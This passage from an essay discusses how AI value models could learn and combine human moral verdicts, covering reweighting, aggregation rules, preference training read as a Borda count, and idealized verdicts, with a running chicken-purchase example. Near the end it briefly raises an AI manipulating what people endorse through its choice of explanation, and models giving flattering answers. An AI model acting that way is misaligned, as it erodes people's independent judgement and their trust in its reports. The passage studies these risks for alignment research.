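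A mismatch between a model and a population reflects fit error and the effects of later training as well as any skew in the training text, so it doesn't measure that skew directly. In the OpinionQA study, models that had only learned to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's further-trained models came closer to liberal, well-educated people with higher incomes. Rebalancing the original text would not have undone that shift.

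### Reweighting

The usual repair for a skewed sample is to count some people's texts more than others'. Each text gets

weight = constituency share / data share

In the meat example, A's texts get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B's get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. An engineer would multiply each text's term in the training objective by its weight. In a set of 1,000 texts, A's 800 would then count as 500, and B's 200 would also count as 500.

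The price is some precision, because half of the result now depends on 200 texts. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted texts that would give an equally precise estimate. If w is the weight of each text, it is

(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640

For a share near one half, going from 1,000 texts to 640 raises the standard error from about 1.6 points to 2.0. That increase is worth accepting to remove a skew of 9 points, and a developer with billions of texts wouldn't notice it.

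Weighting reduces the effective sample more when a group is rarer. If B had written only 10 of the 1,000 texts, each of its texts would have a weight of 50, each of A's would have a weight of about 0.5, and the effective sample would fall to about 40. One sarcastic post from B would then count as much as 99 posts from A. These figures overstate the effective sample if the same people wrote many of the texts. If ten people wrote all 200 of B's texts in the original example, the engineer has mostly learned what those ten people think.

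If B wrote nothing, the formula divides by zero. An engineer can't raise the weight of a group with no data, so the usual next step is to find similar people to stand in for it. For example, *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025) compares GPT-4's social norms with those of several cultures. The researchers recruited annotators for Iran, India and China, but 87.5 per cent of those representing Iran lived in the United States, as did 78.3 per cent of those representing India and half of those representing China. People who have emigrated may describe the norms they grew up with very well, but their own verdicts may differ from those of people who stayed. They may have left partly because they disagreed with those norms, or may have changed their minds since.

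The same problem arises inside a group that does appear in the data. Suppose half of group B never writes anything, and 44 per cent of this silent half think eating meat is wrong, compared with 30 per cent of the half that writes. B's true figure is 37 per cent, so the constituency's is 48.5. Reweighting gives 45, and increasing B's weight further would only pull the estimate towards 30. The formula corrects for how much each group wrote, on the assumption that the writers in each group think like the group's other members.

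### Asking a hundred people

Another repair is to ask a few members of the constituency directly and use their answers to correct the model. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this with 100 human answers per question. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average prediction for everyone + average of (human answer − prediction) for the 100 people

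Suppose a model predicts that 62 per cent of the whole constituency would say that eating meat is wrong. Researchers pick 100 people at random, for whom the model also predicts 62 per cent, and 45 of them say it is wrong. The predictions for the sample are 17 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for the constituency is 45 per cent.

Krsteski's team tried this on Americans' daily calorie intake, whether people live better than their parents did, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used GPT-4o mini and three small open models, and produced the simulated answers in four ways. Without correction, the estimates missed the true averages by 35 to 86 per cent, depending on the method. The best version of the correction reduced the error to between 3 and 5 per cent.

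The model does improve the estimate, but most of the precision comes from the 100 human answers. The best version multiplies the model's predictions by a factor λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the human answers to make the estimate as precise as possible. At λ = 0, the estimate is just the average of the 100 answers. When the researchers used the predictions in full (λ = 1), the model added so much noise that the estimate was only as precise as one from about 57 to 68 human answers alone. With the best λ, it was as precise as one from about 101 to 107 answers on average, and 114 in the most favourable case. A model that predicted individuals better would add more. The researchers also found that, with a fixed number of human answers, it was better to use most of them for the correction than for further training of the model.

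The method needs a random sample of the constituency. If the hundred people come from a crowdsourcing site, the correction moves the estimate towards what crowdworkers think. The method also corrects one question at a time, so correcting 1,000 moral questions would take 100,000 answers. And it corrects the model towards what people report now, which doesn't address the idealization gap.

### Those who can't be asked

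Surveys can't reach the dead, and most of them left no writing. Those who did were an unusual group, since even in 1975 about a third of adults couldn't read. A network can learn some past verdicts from old books, but an engineer who gave each century its proper weight would be giving more weight to the opinions of clergymen and landowners and using them to represent peasants.

The data contain no verdicts from future people. An engineer could extrapolate from trends, for example by assuming that concern for animals will keep growing, but this is a forecast from present people's data, not a sample of future people's verdicts. Those verdicts will also depend partly on what present people do. If everyone grows up asking a network whether eating meat is wrong, its answers may shape the verdicts it was supposed to predict. I don't see how to assign a weight to a group whose size and opinions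 depend on how we use the resulting model.

Chickens are missing for a different reason. A hen can dislike a crowded shed, and an experimenter can measure how hard she will work to leave it, but she has no opinion on whether keeping her there is wrong. On most of the views in the earlier table, she doesn't need one for her suffering to count. Firth's observer, for example, takes it into account although she isn't a member of the constituency. An engineer who wanted the network to reflect this would need good information about what hens experience, which even a balanced sample of human opinion doesn't guarantee.

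If a view counted animals' own responses and weighted them by headcount, humans would have very little say, because farms raise far more chickens each year than there are people. People do write on behalf of chickens, but they appointed themselves, and a campaigner and a poultry company will both claim to know what is good for the birds.

### What the skew means on each view

For Firth, all the filters above cause only evidence errors, which should shrink as the network's predictions get closer to idealized verdicts. In the meat example, A and B differ by 50 points in what they write, 30 in what they sincerely think and 20 in what they would think under ideal conditions. Because A's share is 0.3 too high, these differences skew the result by 15, 9 and 6 points. The last figure would be zero if all ideal observers, or all of Smith's fully rational agents, agreed.

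There is some evidence that deliberation shrinks the skew from an unrepresentative sample. During the weekend of deliberation in Dallas, the difference between Democrats' and Republicans' average ratings of bonds for newborns fell from 4.1 points to 2.1 on the ten-point scale. If Democrats had made up 80 per cent of the sample instead of half, the overall average would have been skewed by 1.2 points before the weekend and 0.6 after it. A network that learns only from undeliberated verdicts doesn't get this reduction. The people missing from its data may also be the ones who know the relevant facts, such as people who have worked in a chicken shed, few of whom were probably among the 137 crowdworkers.

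On Lewis's theory, the mix of people in the data can change what the network is modelling. Suppose the idealized figures concern what people would desire to desire, and "we" share a value if at least three-quarters of us have that disposition. The figure is 76 per cent for the data's mix but 70 per cent for the constituency's, so the network would wrongly classify the value as shared. Reweighting the data would fix this if we knew who belonged to the constituency.

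Reweighting is less useful on Brandt's view. If the qualified judges in two societies would react differently to children's rough play with birds, each society has its own correct verdict. Mixing the two societies' verdicts produces a figure that depends on how many people from each are in the data, and even a balanced mixture represents neither society's standard. The network should predict each group's verdicts separately, which requires enough text from both.

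Street's view goes further, because the standard for a particular shopper comes from that shopper's own values. No mix of the population is right, even one that matches its actual makeup. In the formula, the shopper should have all the weight, so the effective sample is whatever that one person has written. Other people's text counts only as evidence that can help the network guess what someone with the shopper's values would conclude about the chicken. Text from a few people with similar values may be better evidence than a representative sample of the world.

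For Scanlon, it matters whether an objection appears in the data, not how many people raise it. One serious complaint from chicken-shed workers might be enough to reject a principle that allows the present sheds. Suppose these workers are 1 person in 200. If researchers hire 137 annotators at random, the chance of missing the group is 0.995¹³⁷, or about 50 per cent. With 1,000 annotators it would be under 1 per cent, but only if the hiring were random, and people who work long shifts in a shed are probably not on crowdsourcing sites.

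Giving the complaint more weight in the data doesn't make it a stronger objection. But without extra weight, a network that learns to predict the usual response will treat something that 1 person in 200 writes as very unlikely. An engineer who takes Scanlon's view would do better to send someone to the sheds to ask what the workers object to, and then have the network keep a list of objections instead of a percentage.

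## Combining many verdicts into one

A network that learns from people who disagree about an act and then gives a single verdict on it must have combined their verdicts somehow. Developers seldom say what rule they used. Often they never deliberately chose one, and it resulted from how they cleaned the labels, trained the network or read off its answer.

Suppose five annotators rate buying the supermarket chicken on a scale from −4 (very wrong) to +4 (very good). Three give it +1 and two give it −4.

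| Rule | Combined verdict |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Okay, by 3 to 2 |
| Average rating | (3 × 1 − 2 × 4)/5 = −1, so mildly wrong |
| Count any objection | Wrong |
| Unanimity | None |
| Most probable answer | "Okay" every time |
| Answer drawn at random from the predicted spread | "Okay" 60 per cent of the time |

All of these rules except unanimity are commonly used. The *Agreement Is Not Alignment* study scored models against majority labels, and Dillion and colleagues scored them against averages. Delphi's training objective rewards a network for learning the whole spread of answers, but a program that then prints only the most probable answer is in effect taking a vote. It reports only the largest group's view, even if the network has learned exactly how divided people are.

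### Rules in the labels

The rule for combining verdicts also affects how good a model looks. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) review earlier tests of whether language models can tell which moral values, such as care or loyalty, a text expresses. One study counted a value as present only if a majority of annotators had marked it, and reported that the models did better than people. Another counted a value if at least one annotator had marked it, and found that the models missed more values than expected.

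Skorski and Landowska instead estimate how reliable each annotator is and give the reliable ones more weight. Say one annotator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, and the first marks a tweet as expressing loyalty while the other two don't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the tweet expresses loyalty are

(0.9/0.1) / (0.6/0.4)² = 9/2.25 = 4 to 1

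so one good annotator outvotes two mediocre ones. On this method, three leading models of 2025 missed 19.4 per cent of the moral content on average, while people missed 52.7 per cent.

There was no answer key to check annotators against, so the method infers their reliability from the pattern of agreement among them. Because it assumes that each text has one true label, an annotator who marks tweets differently because they understand loyalty differently will look much like a careless one.

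*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to language models' own ratings of 42,501 dilemmas from Reddit. Models have more influence on the combined verdict if their scores are consistent and close to 0 or 1. A model therefore loses influence if it gives 0.5 to dilemmas that divide people. The researchers then adjust models that stray from the consensus. They aim for coherence rather than correctness because, they say, such dilemmas rarely have an objectively correct answer. That aim is reasonable, but on a response-dependent view there is a correct answer, and models can be coherent while sharing an error.

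### Preference training as an election

Most chatbots go through a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns a score u for each answer such that

P(people prefer a to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

and developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high scores. The formula assumes that answers lie on one scale of quality and that people read the scale with some noise. It has no place for two groups who want different things.

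Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when such groups exist and the data don't record who made which comparison, the scores rank answers by a voting rule called Borda count. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and none to their last.

Take three possible answers to a question about the chicken:

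- A: "It's fine."
- B: "It's fine, but buy from a better farm if you can afford to."
- C: "It's wrong."

Three of five voters rank them A, B, C. The other two, who care about the birds but dislike flat condemnation, rank them B, C, A. A majority puts A first, and A also beats each of the others by 3 votes to 2. But the Borda points are

- A: 3 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 6
- B: 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7
- C: 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2

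so B wins, and a chatbot trained on these people's comparisons would learn to prefer B.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the theorem. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons against each of B and C, so its average is 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, an average of 70 per cent, so B must get the higher score. The fitted reward model predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. Collecting more comparisons from these voters won't help, because no set of scores fits all three win rates.

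B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while two of the five rank A last. The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary, held that an option that beats each of the others head-to-head should win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that the argument between their followers is still unsettled.

More awkwardly, the result between A and B depends on which other options are on the ballot. Without C, A wins by 3 to 2. If C stays and someone adds a paraphrase of A that every voter ranks just below the original, A beats B by 11 points to 9. Halpern and colleagues think this is a particular danger when a language model writes the candidate answers, because it may phrase one idea in ten ways and another in two. One repair gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count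 as close.

Siththaranjan's team point out that annotators can also exploit the rule. If the three voters who like A pretend to rank B last, A gets 6 points, C gets 5 and B gets 4. These voters misreport to influence the model, and anonymity does not discourage that.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer, so real training only approximates a Borda count. Small changes to the procedure also change the rule. Developers often replace the annotators' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that this yields the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many one-to-one contests they win. Under this rule A comes first, because it wins two contests. So two companies could ask the same five people the same questions and train their chatbots towards different answers.

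Developers could at least choose the voting rule deliberately. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) designed training objectives that approximate different voting rules, including Copeland's, and worked out which standard requirements for a fair vote each one meets. No rule meets them all, and majority preferences can also form a cycle. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows. That can't hold for every population, since people who mostly agree produce no cycle, however many of them there are. No single score can represent a cycle when one does occur. Halpern's group describe training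 methods that aim instead for a lottery over the answers, which in this example would give each answer a third of the time.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for poorer students. Suppose mentioning the grant reduces the benefit to 80 per cent of the students by 1 unit each and gives the other 20 per cent 10 units each. The average effect is −0.8 + 2 = +1.2, so an average of ratings would favour mentioning it, but comparisons go 80 to 20 against. The team proved that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly and bitterly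 divided, but two per person can under fairly mild conditions.

### Majorities that contradict themselves

Combining verdicts gets harder when the answer to one question affects the answer to another. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses three judges who must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

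| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant goes free if the judges vote only on liability, but has to pay if they vote on the premises and draw the conclusion from the results. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

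Combining verdicts can have a worse result than a split. In another of their cases, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each doubts a different condition, so all three reject the sacrifice, although for any given condition, two of the three think it is met. A group that reasons from the majority view on each condition would then make a sacrifice that all its members oppose.

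List and Pettit prove that any procedure, not just majority voting, will sometimes produce an inconsistent set of judgements if it accepts whatever consistent views people hold, treats everyone equally and applies the same rule to every question.

### Idealizing before or after combining

Moral verdicts often rest on several premises too, so the result can depend on whether we idealize people before or after we combine their views. Ann, Ben and Cara are considering the supermarket chicken. All three think buying it is wrong only if two things are true: that a bird's suffering can make an act wrong, and that a shopper shares the blame for how a farm treats its animals even if one purchase changes nothing. Ann accepts only the claim about suffering, Ben only the claim about blame, and Cara both. To isolate the effect of the order, suppose they would hold these same views under ideal conditions.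 This is possible because neither claim is a plain matter of fact that full information must settle.

If we idealize each person and then count their verdicts, the result is 2 to 1 that buying the chicken isn't wrong. If we combine the verdicts first, the group holds that the bird's suffering counts, that the shopper shares the blame, and that the purchase is fine. Ideal conditions presumably include consistency, so the group would have to revise at least one of these views. It could keep both premises and conclude that the purchase is wrong or, as List and Pettit note, it could give up a premise. The individual views don't determine which it would do.

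Lewis, Smith and Street all idealize individuals first and combine their verdicts afterwards, if at all. "What humanity would want if people knew more" could mean that, or it could mean combining people's verdicts first and then idealizing the group. A network trained on majority labels has combined first. It may learn to answer the three questions about the chicken with "yes", "yes" and "it's okay", and each answer may accurately predict the majority's. Making the network more consistent then amounts to idealizing the group. A check for pairs of contradictory labels, like the one Alizadeh's team used, would miss the contradiction here because it appears only when all three answers are taken together.

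Combining verdicts before idealizing them also discards information needed to idealize them. In the worked example about meat, 45 per cent of the constituency sincerely object now and 70 per cent would object under ideal conditions. A majority label records only "not wrong". An engineer with only the label can't tell whether 45 per cent objected or 5 per cent, and those two populations would probably object at very different rates after visiting a chicken shed.

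### Where the disagreement goes

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found that, on Reddit dilemmas, models matched people where people agreed but often settled on one answer where people were divided. A model that always gave the majority's answer would show a similar pattern, because its error in predicting the share of people on each side would equal the size of the minority: 5 percentage points when people split 95 to 5, and 45 when they split 55 to 45.

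Telling the models to answer as people of various ages and genders didn't help. The average gap was about 28 points, compared with 25 for the GPT models without such instructions. Varying the values the models reasoned from improved the match with human judgements by 64 per cent. The researchers counted which values human commenters had invoked on each topic, drew a different set for each run and told the model to reason from it. The models, among them GPT-4o mini and o1, are old now, but the result suggests that they could produce much of the missing disagreement and that the usual way of asking suppressed it. A developer would still need human comments on a topic to know which values to draw.

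Siththaranjan and colleagues studied how disagreement between annotators disappears in a reward model, using a dataset in which they knew the source of the disagreement. Half of the comparisons came from annotators who judged which answer was more helpful, and half from annotators who judged which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52 per cent of the time, and one trained only on harmlessness did so 4 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on both halves, without labels showing which was which, preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time, a rate that matches neither group of annotators.

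Their remedy is to learn a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that something unrecorded, such as who was judging, affects the verdict. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range instead of the middle, one version's preference for harmful answers fell from 32 to 13 per cent, and it was no worse at judging helpfulness. Ranking by the bottom of the range is also an aggregation rule, and it gives serious objections much more influence than an average does.

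Recruiting more varied annotators addresses a different error. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that changing the electorate doesn't by itself fix the faults of the voting rule. Even if Ann, Ben and Cara were a perfectly representative sample, their combined verdicts would contradict one another just as badly.

A system can also list conflicting considerations without combining them into one verdict. *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on an act and labels each as supporting the act, opposing it or possibly either. If the act is lying to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it. The training data cover 31,000 situations taken from questions that visitors typed into the Delphi demo. GPT-4 wrote the considerations, and three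 annotators unanimously approved 91 per cent of those they checked. Annotators hardly ever added missing considerations when asked to, but that may be because omissions are hard to notice. The list keeps the disagreement visible, but anyone deciding whether to tell the lie must still weigh one side against the other.

### When the rule is only an estimator

On Firth's view, counting people's verdicts is only a way of estimating an ideal observer's reaction, so a poor rule causes an evidence error. Majority voting can be an excellent estimator, as Condorcet showed in 1785. If n people (an odd number) judge independently, and each has probability p of being right, the probability that the majority is right is

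Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. With 101 judges who are each right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each is right with probability 0.4, it is right only about 2 per cent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives the general result: as the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it.

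The chance p that a randomly drawn person's verdict matches that of ideal observers is surely high for everyday cases such as kicking a dog, but it may not be for eating meat. If ideal observers would disapprove of eating meat, and 45 per cent of the constituency now do, then p is 0.45. The majority verdict of 101 people drawn at random would then be correct about 16 per cent of the time, and that of 1,001 people less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

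Annotators' errors are independent less often than it might seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even people who work alone can make the same mistakes, because they share evidence and ways of thinking. Suppose that on three-quarters of moral questions the evidence people share points to the right answer, and each person is right with probability 0.7. On the other quarter it misleads them, as an idyllic picture on a packet of chicken might, and each is right with probability 0.3. Overall, each person is still right 60 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), the same as before. But a majority of 101 is now right almost always on the first kind of question and almost never on the second, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time overall, compared with 98 per cent if errors were independent. Adding more annotators would not raise it above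 75 per cent.

For Firth, then, a developer should use whatever rule estimates best, which might well mean giving more weight to reliable judges, or to the few who have seen the inside of a shed. The same goes for Smith, who expects all fully rational agents to agree. If idealized people all agreed, the rule for combining *their* verdicts would hardly matter, since majority rule, an average and a Borda count all return a unanimous verdict unchanged. Preference training doesn't always preserve a unanimous verdict. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that when a reward model has to score every answer with the same limited set of parameters, it can rank answer B above answer A even though every annotator preferred A. The parameters that best fit all the other comparisons may get that one backwards.

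### When the rule is part of the standard

On Lewis's theory, whether something is a value for us depends on how many of us would desire to desire it, so the rule for combining verdicts helps define what the network should predict, and training with the wrong rule is a target error. Giving reliable annotators more weight is also suspect on this theory. The weighting may help us find out what people's dispositions are, but once we know them, it would reduce the influence of people whose dispositions are part of the standard. On Brandt's view, pooling two groups whose qualified judges disagree is a target error whichever rule is used.

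Rawls requires unanimity, but unanimity among actual annotators wouldn't be enough, because they aren't behind the veil of ignorance. A hundred shoppers who all approve of cheap chicken know that they are shoppers and not slaughterhouse workers. Their vote is evidence about what people behind the veil would choose only to the extent that they would vote the same way if they didn't know their own positions.

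Scanlon's test conflicts with vote counts more directly. Suppose that a principle permitting the present sheds saves each of 199 shoppers 1 unit of hardship but imposes 100 units on one worker, who develops lung disease. A vote goes 199 to 1 in favour. The average effect is (199 − 100)/200, or about half a unit of benefit per person, so averaging favours the principle too. Scanlon compares the worker's 100 units with the 1 unit that any single shopper saves, so the principle fails. *MaxMin-RLHF*, which *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) mentions as an alternative to ordinary preference training, comes closer to Scanlon's test because it trains for the group that the model serves worst. But it doesn't check whether that group's preferences are reasonable, as Scanlon would, so a shopper who is furious about paying 20 pence more could block a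 principle as effectively as the sick worker.

On Street's view, there may be nothing to combine. The right verdict for Ann depends on Ann's values, even if Ben and Cara outvote her on whether shoppers share the blame. If a network gives Ann the majority's answer, she learns what other people think rather than which verdict is right for her. Averaging Ann's own answers is still modestly useful if they vary from day to day.

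## Asking the network for idealized verdicts

A network that has learned from writing about what people think might also predict what they would think under better conditions. In the worked example about meat, 45 per cent of the constituency sincerely call eating meat wrong. An engineer could instead ask the network what share would call it wrong if they knew the facts, imagined the birds' lives vividly and had no stake in the answer. The correct answer in the example is 70 per cent. A network that came close to that figure would remove most of the largest error without anyone collecting new verdicts.

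### Ways of asking

The easiest method is a direct prompt. The engineer describes the act, states the ideal conditions, names the constituency and asks what share of its members would disapprove. If the prompt mentions only "ideal people", the network will probably default to whichever conditions and constituency are most common in its training text.

Simulated deliberation takes more work. The engineer writes a few hundred personas from survey records, each with an age, region, party and so on, and has a language model answer moral questions as each persona. The engineer then gives the model balanced briefings, has it generate discussions among small groups of personas, and asks the same questions again. The final answers are the estimate of people's idealized verdicts.

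An engineer can also train a network on records of people changing their minds. Each record holds a person i, their verdict v₀, the information q they then received, and their later verdict v₁. Training minimizes −Σ log p(v₁ | v₀, q, i). To predict a verdict after more information than anyone in the data received, the engineer feeds the predicted verdict back in as v₀, adds another piece of information, and repeats. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the total error after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 10 points (2 × √25), whereas an error of 1 point in the same direction at every step adds up to 25 points.

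Good records of this kind are scarce. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run over 150 deliberative polls, and Hewitt and colleagues took their benchmark from four of the largest American ones, on democratic reform, climate and energy, and AI. Those topics are quite different from a shopper's choice of dinner. Memoirs and forums where people say which reply changed their mind provide many looser records, but these seldom include what else the person had learned in the meantime.

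### Coherent extrapolated volition

MIRI's side had the most ambitious version of the idea in mind in the 2023 argument about human values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it as a goal for a very powerful AI, not as a definition of goodness. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", box B, which Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

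The AI would work out what humanity as a whole would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. If the shopper knew more, they would have the facts about the chicken shed, and if they thought faster, they would get through the arguments about whether one purchase matters. Yudkowsky illustrates the wish to be better people with Fred, who decides to murder Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The extrapolation leaves out the murder, much as Lewis's theory disregards a desire that a person wishes they didn't have. To account for people growing up together, the AI would also predict how they would influence one another, instead of extrapolating each person in isolation.

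Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with an extrapolation. "Spread" is unpredictability, as with the people whose verdict on meat depends on what they learn first. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one but complain if not offered one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a result at a short distance, need long education and argument at a medium distance, and find the result incomprehensible at a long distance.

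His rule for combining people's preferences weighs strength and clarity as well as numbers, so a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one of 10 per cent. He would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

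When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky's AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down. An ordinary language model usually gives a figure for any question, so an engineer who wants this safeguard has to build it separately.

### Why a network might succeed

As with Kawall's bat, a network could predict an ideal observer's reactions without having the observer's abilities. Kawall also thinks people have good evidence of those reactions. As they learn more about a case and notice their own biases, often because someone else points them out, their judgements should come closer to the observer's.

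Moral exemplars provide more evidence. Kawall discusses Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and opened a house for homeless people in New York in 1933. She was well informed about poverty, and her attitudes suggest what an even better-informed, virtuous observer would approve of. Anyone who thinks more information would have turned her against such work would need to explain how. A network could learn from the writings of thousands of such people, and from the arguments that changed other people's minds about slavery or child labour.

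Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026) adds a more general reason for optimism. People presumably already know a good deal about philosophy, and AI can plausibly mimic whatever lets them know it. Philosophy also needs no laboratory, so progress could be quick.

These arguments are strongest for cases like torture, where well-informed people already agree. Exemplars help less with eating meat, because people as widely admired as Gandhi have disagreed with him about it. Kawall also concedes that we can't know some relevant facts, such as the motives of a very good liar or consequences nobody could foresee. He replies that a person who acts carefully on what they know can be justified even if the act isn't right. That may excuse the person, but a network that predicted the observer would approve of the act would still be wrong.

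### No examples to learn from

No training set is labelled with verdicts given under ideal conditions, because nobody has been in those conditions. The training text does contain claims about what verdicts people would reach under them. For example, a vegan might write that anyone who saw a chicken shed would stop buying chicken, and a farmer might write that anyone who understood farming would stop objecting to it.

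Suppose that, in the meat example, 90 per cent of the writers who condemn eating meat also write that ideal observers would condemn it, and 20 per cent of the other writers agree. Since 60 per cent of the text condemns it, the share predicting condemnation is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

or 62 per cent. If the engineer reweights the text so that groups A and B count equally, 45 per cent condemn eating meat and the share falls to 51.5. The true idealized figure of 70 plays no part in either calculation. If it were 30, people would have written the same text, and training would have produced the same network.

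Asking the network what an ideal observer would say can bring back all four errors. Some writers want to please their friends, so they exaggerate what the observer would say. Philosophers, a small and unusual group, write most of the explicit discussion of the subject. A sincere guess can be wrong because the guesser lacks relevant experience, such as having seen a shed. Outputting the most probable guess amounts to taking a vote among the guessers.

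A network may also have learned how people react to particular facts, for example from the memoirs of former shed workers. It could then combine those reactions into a forecast that nobody has written down, instead of copying people's guesses. The wording of its answer won't show which it did. An engineer can find out only by testing the network on questions whose right answers are known but absent from the training text.

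### Teaching the method instead

Even if people can't supply idealized verdicts, they might be able to teach a network how to reach them. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith uses "human-like philosophy" to mean philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He focuses on how people use reflective equilibrium to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, such as whether medical experiments on pigs are morally acceptable. There may be no single correct way to extend existing moral practice to that question, but people may still care that an AI extends it the way they would. If so, teaching an AI ethics would be more like raising it in a culture than like teaching it physics.

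Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to extend human ethics as humans would by default, since a superintelligence could predict how humans would do it. He thinks it is harder to make an AI disposed to reason that way. This is encouraging for a descriptive value model, which has to forecast how people would reason but doesn't have to act on the result. The engineer would still have to get the model to report that forecast rather than a more popular or flattering answer.

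The proposal eases the shortage of labels. Someone who doesn't know what an ideal observer would think of the chicken can still spot a bad step in an argument, such as counting the farmer's costs twice. But "what humans would endorse on reflection" is another idealized verdict, this time about methods, and nobody has labels for those either. Carlsmith recognizes much of this problem, noting that in ethics no experiment ever shows who was right and a consensus can be mistaken. He also accepts that different people might endorse different methods on reflection, and leaves open whose methods an AI should follow.

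Asking people directly doesn't always help. In one of Carlsmith's cases, an AI can foresee that people's answers will depend on how it explains a problem, so its choice of explanation determines what they "endorse". He considers this kind of manipulation one of the few philosophical problems that can't wait, though he thinks AIs can get many other questions somewhat wrong without disaster.

### Forecasting opinion after deliberation

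The nearest thing to an answer key is what people think after a deliberative poll. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used the results of America in One Room, the deliberative poll held over a weekend in Dallas. They had GPT-5.1 answer 72 questions as 526 personas based on the participants, before and after reading briefings on the issues. Four other models answered 20 of the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered as all 526 personas, and the other three answered as 100 of them. The table shows how much average hostility towards the other party changed on a ten-point scale, on questions such as whether "those people" think clearly.

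| | Change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Actual participants | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |

GPT-5.1 did better on policy questions than on questions about the other party. Its answers moved in the opposite direction from the participants' on 12 of the 47 policy questions and on four of the five about the other party. Wali and Tayyab think the models fall back on stereotypes of partisans.

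They also replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles on subjects such as pasta and chess. Hostility then fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the drop among people who had spent a weekend deliberating. So a change in a persona's answer isn't necessarily a response to the information in the briefings.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the participants talked with one another and questioned experts, while the personas only read. Information alone changed few minds in earlier polls, so DeepSeek's tiny movement may be closer to how people would respond if they only read. But adding discussion between personas didn't solve the problem. It cut GPT-5.1's error to a rise of 0.17 points but increased Gemini's movement from 6.5 to 18 times that of the human participants.

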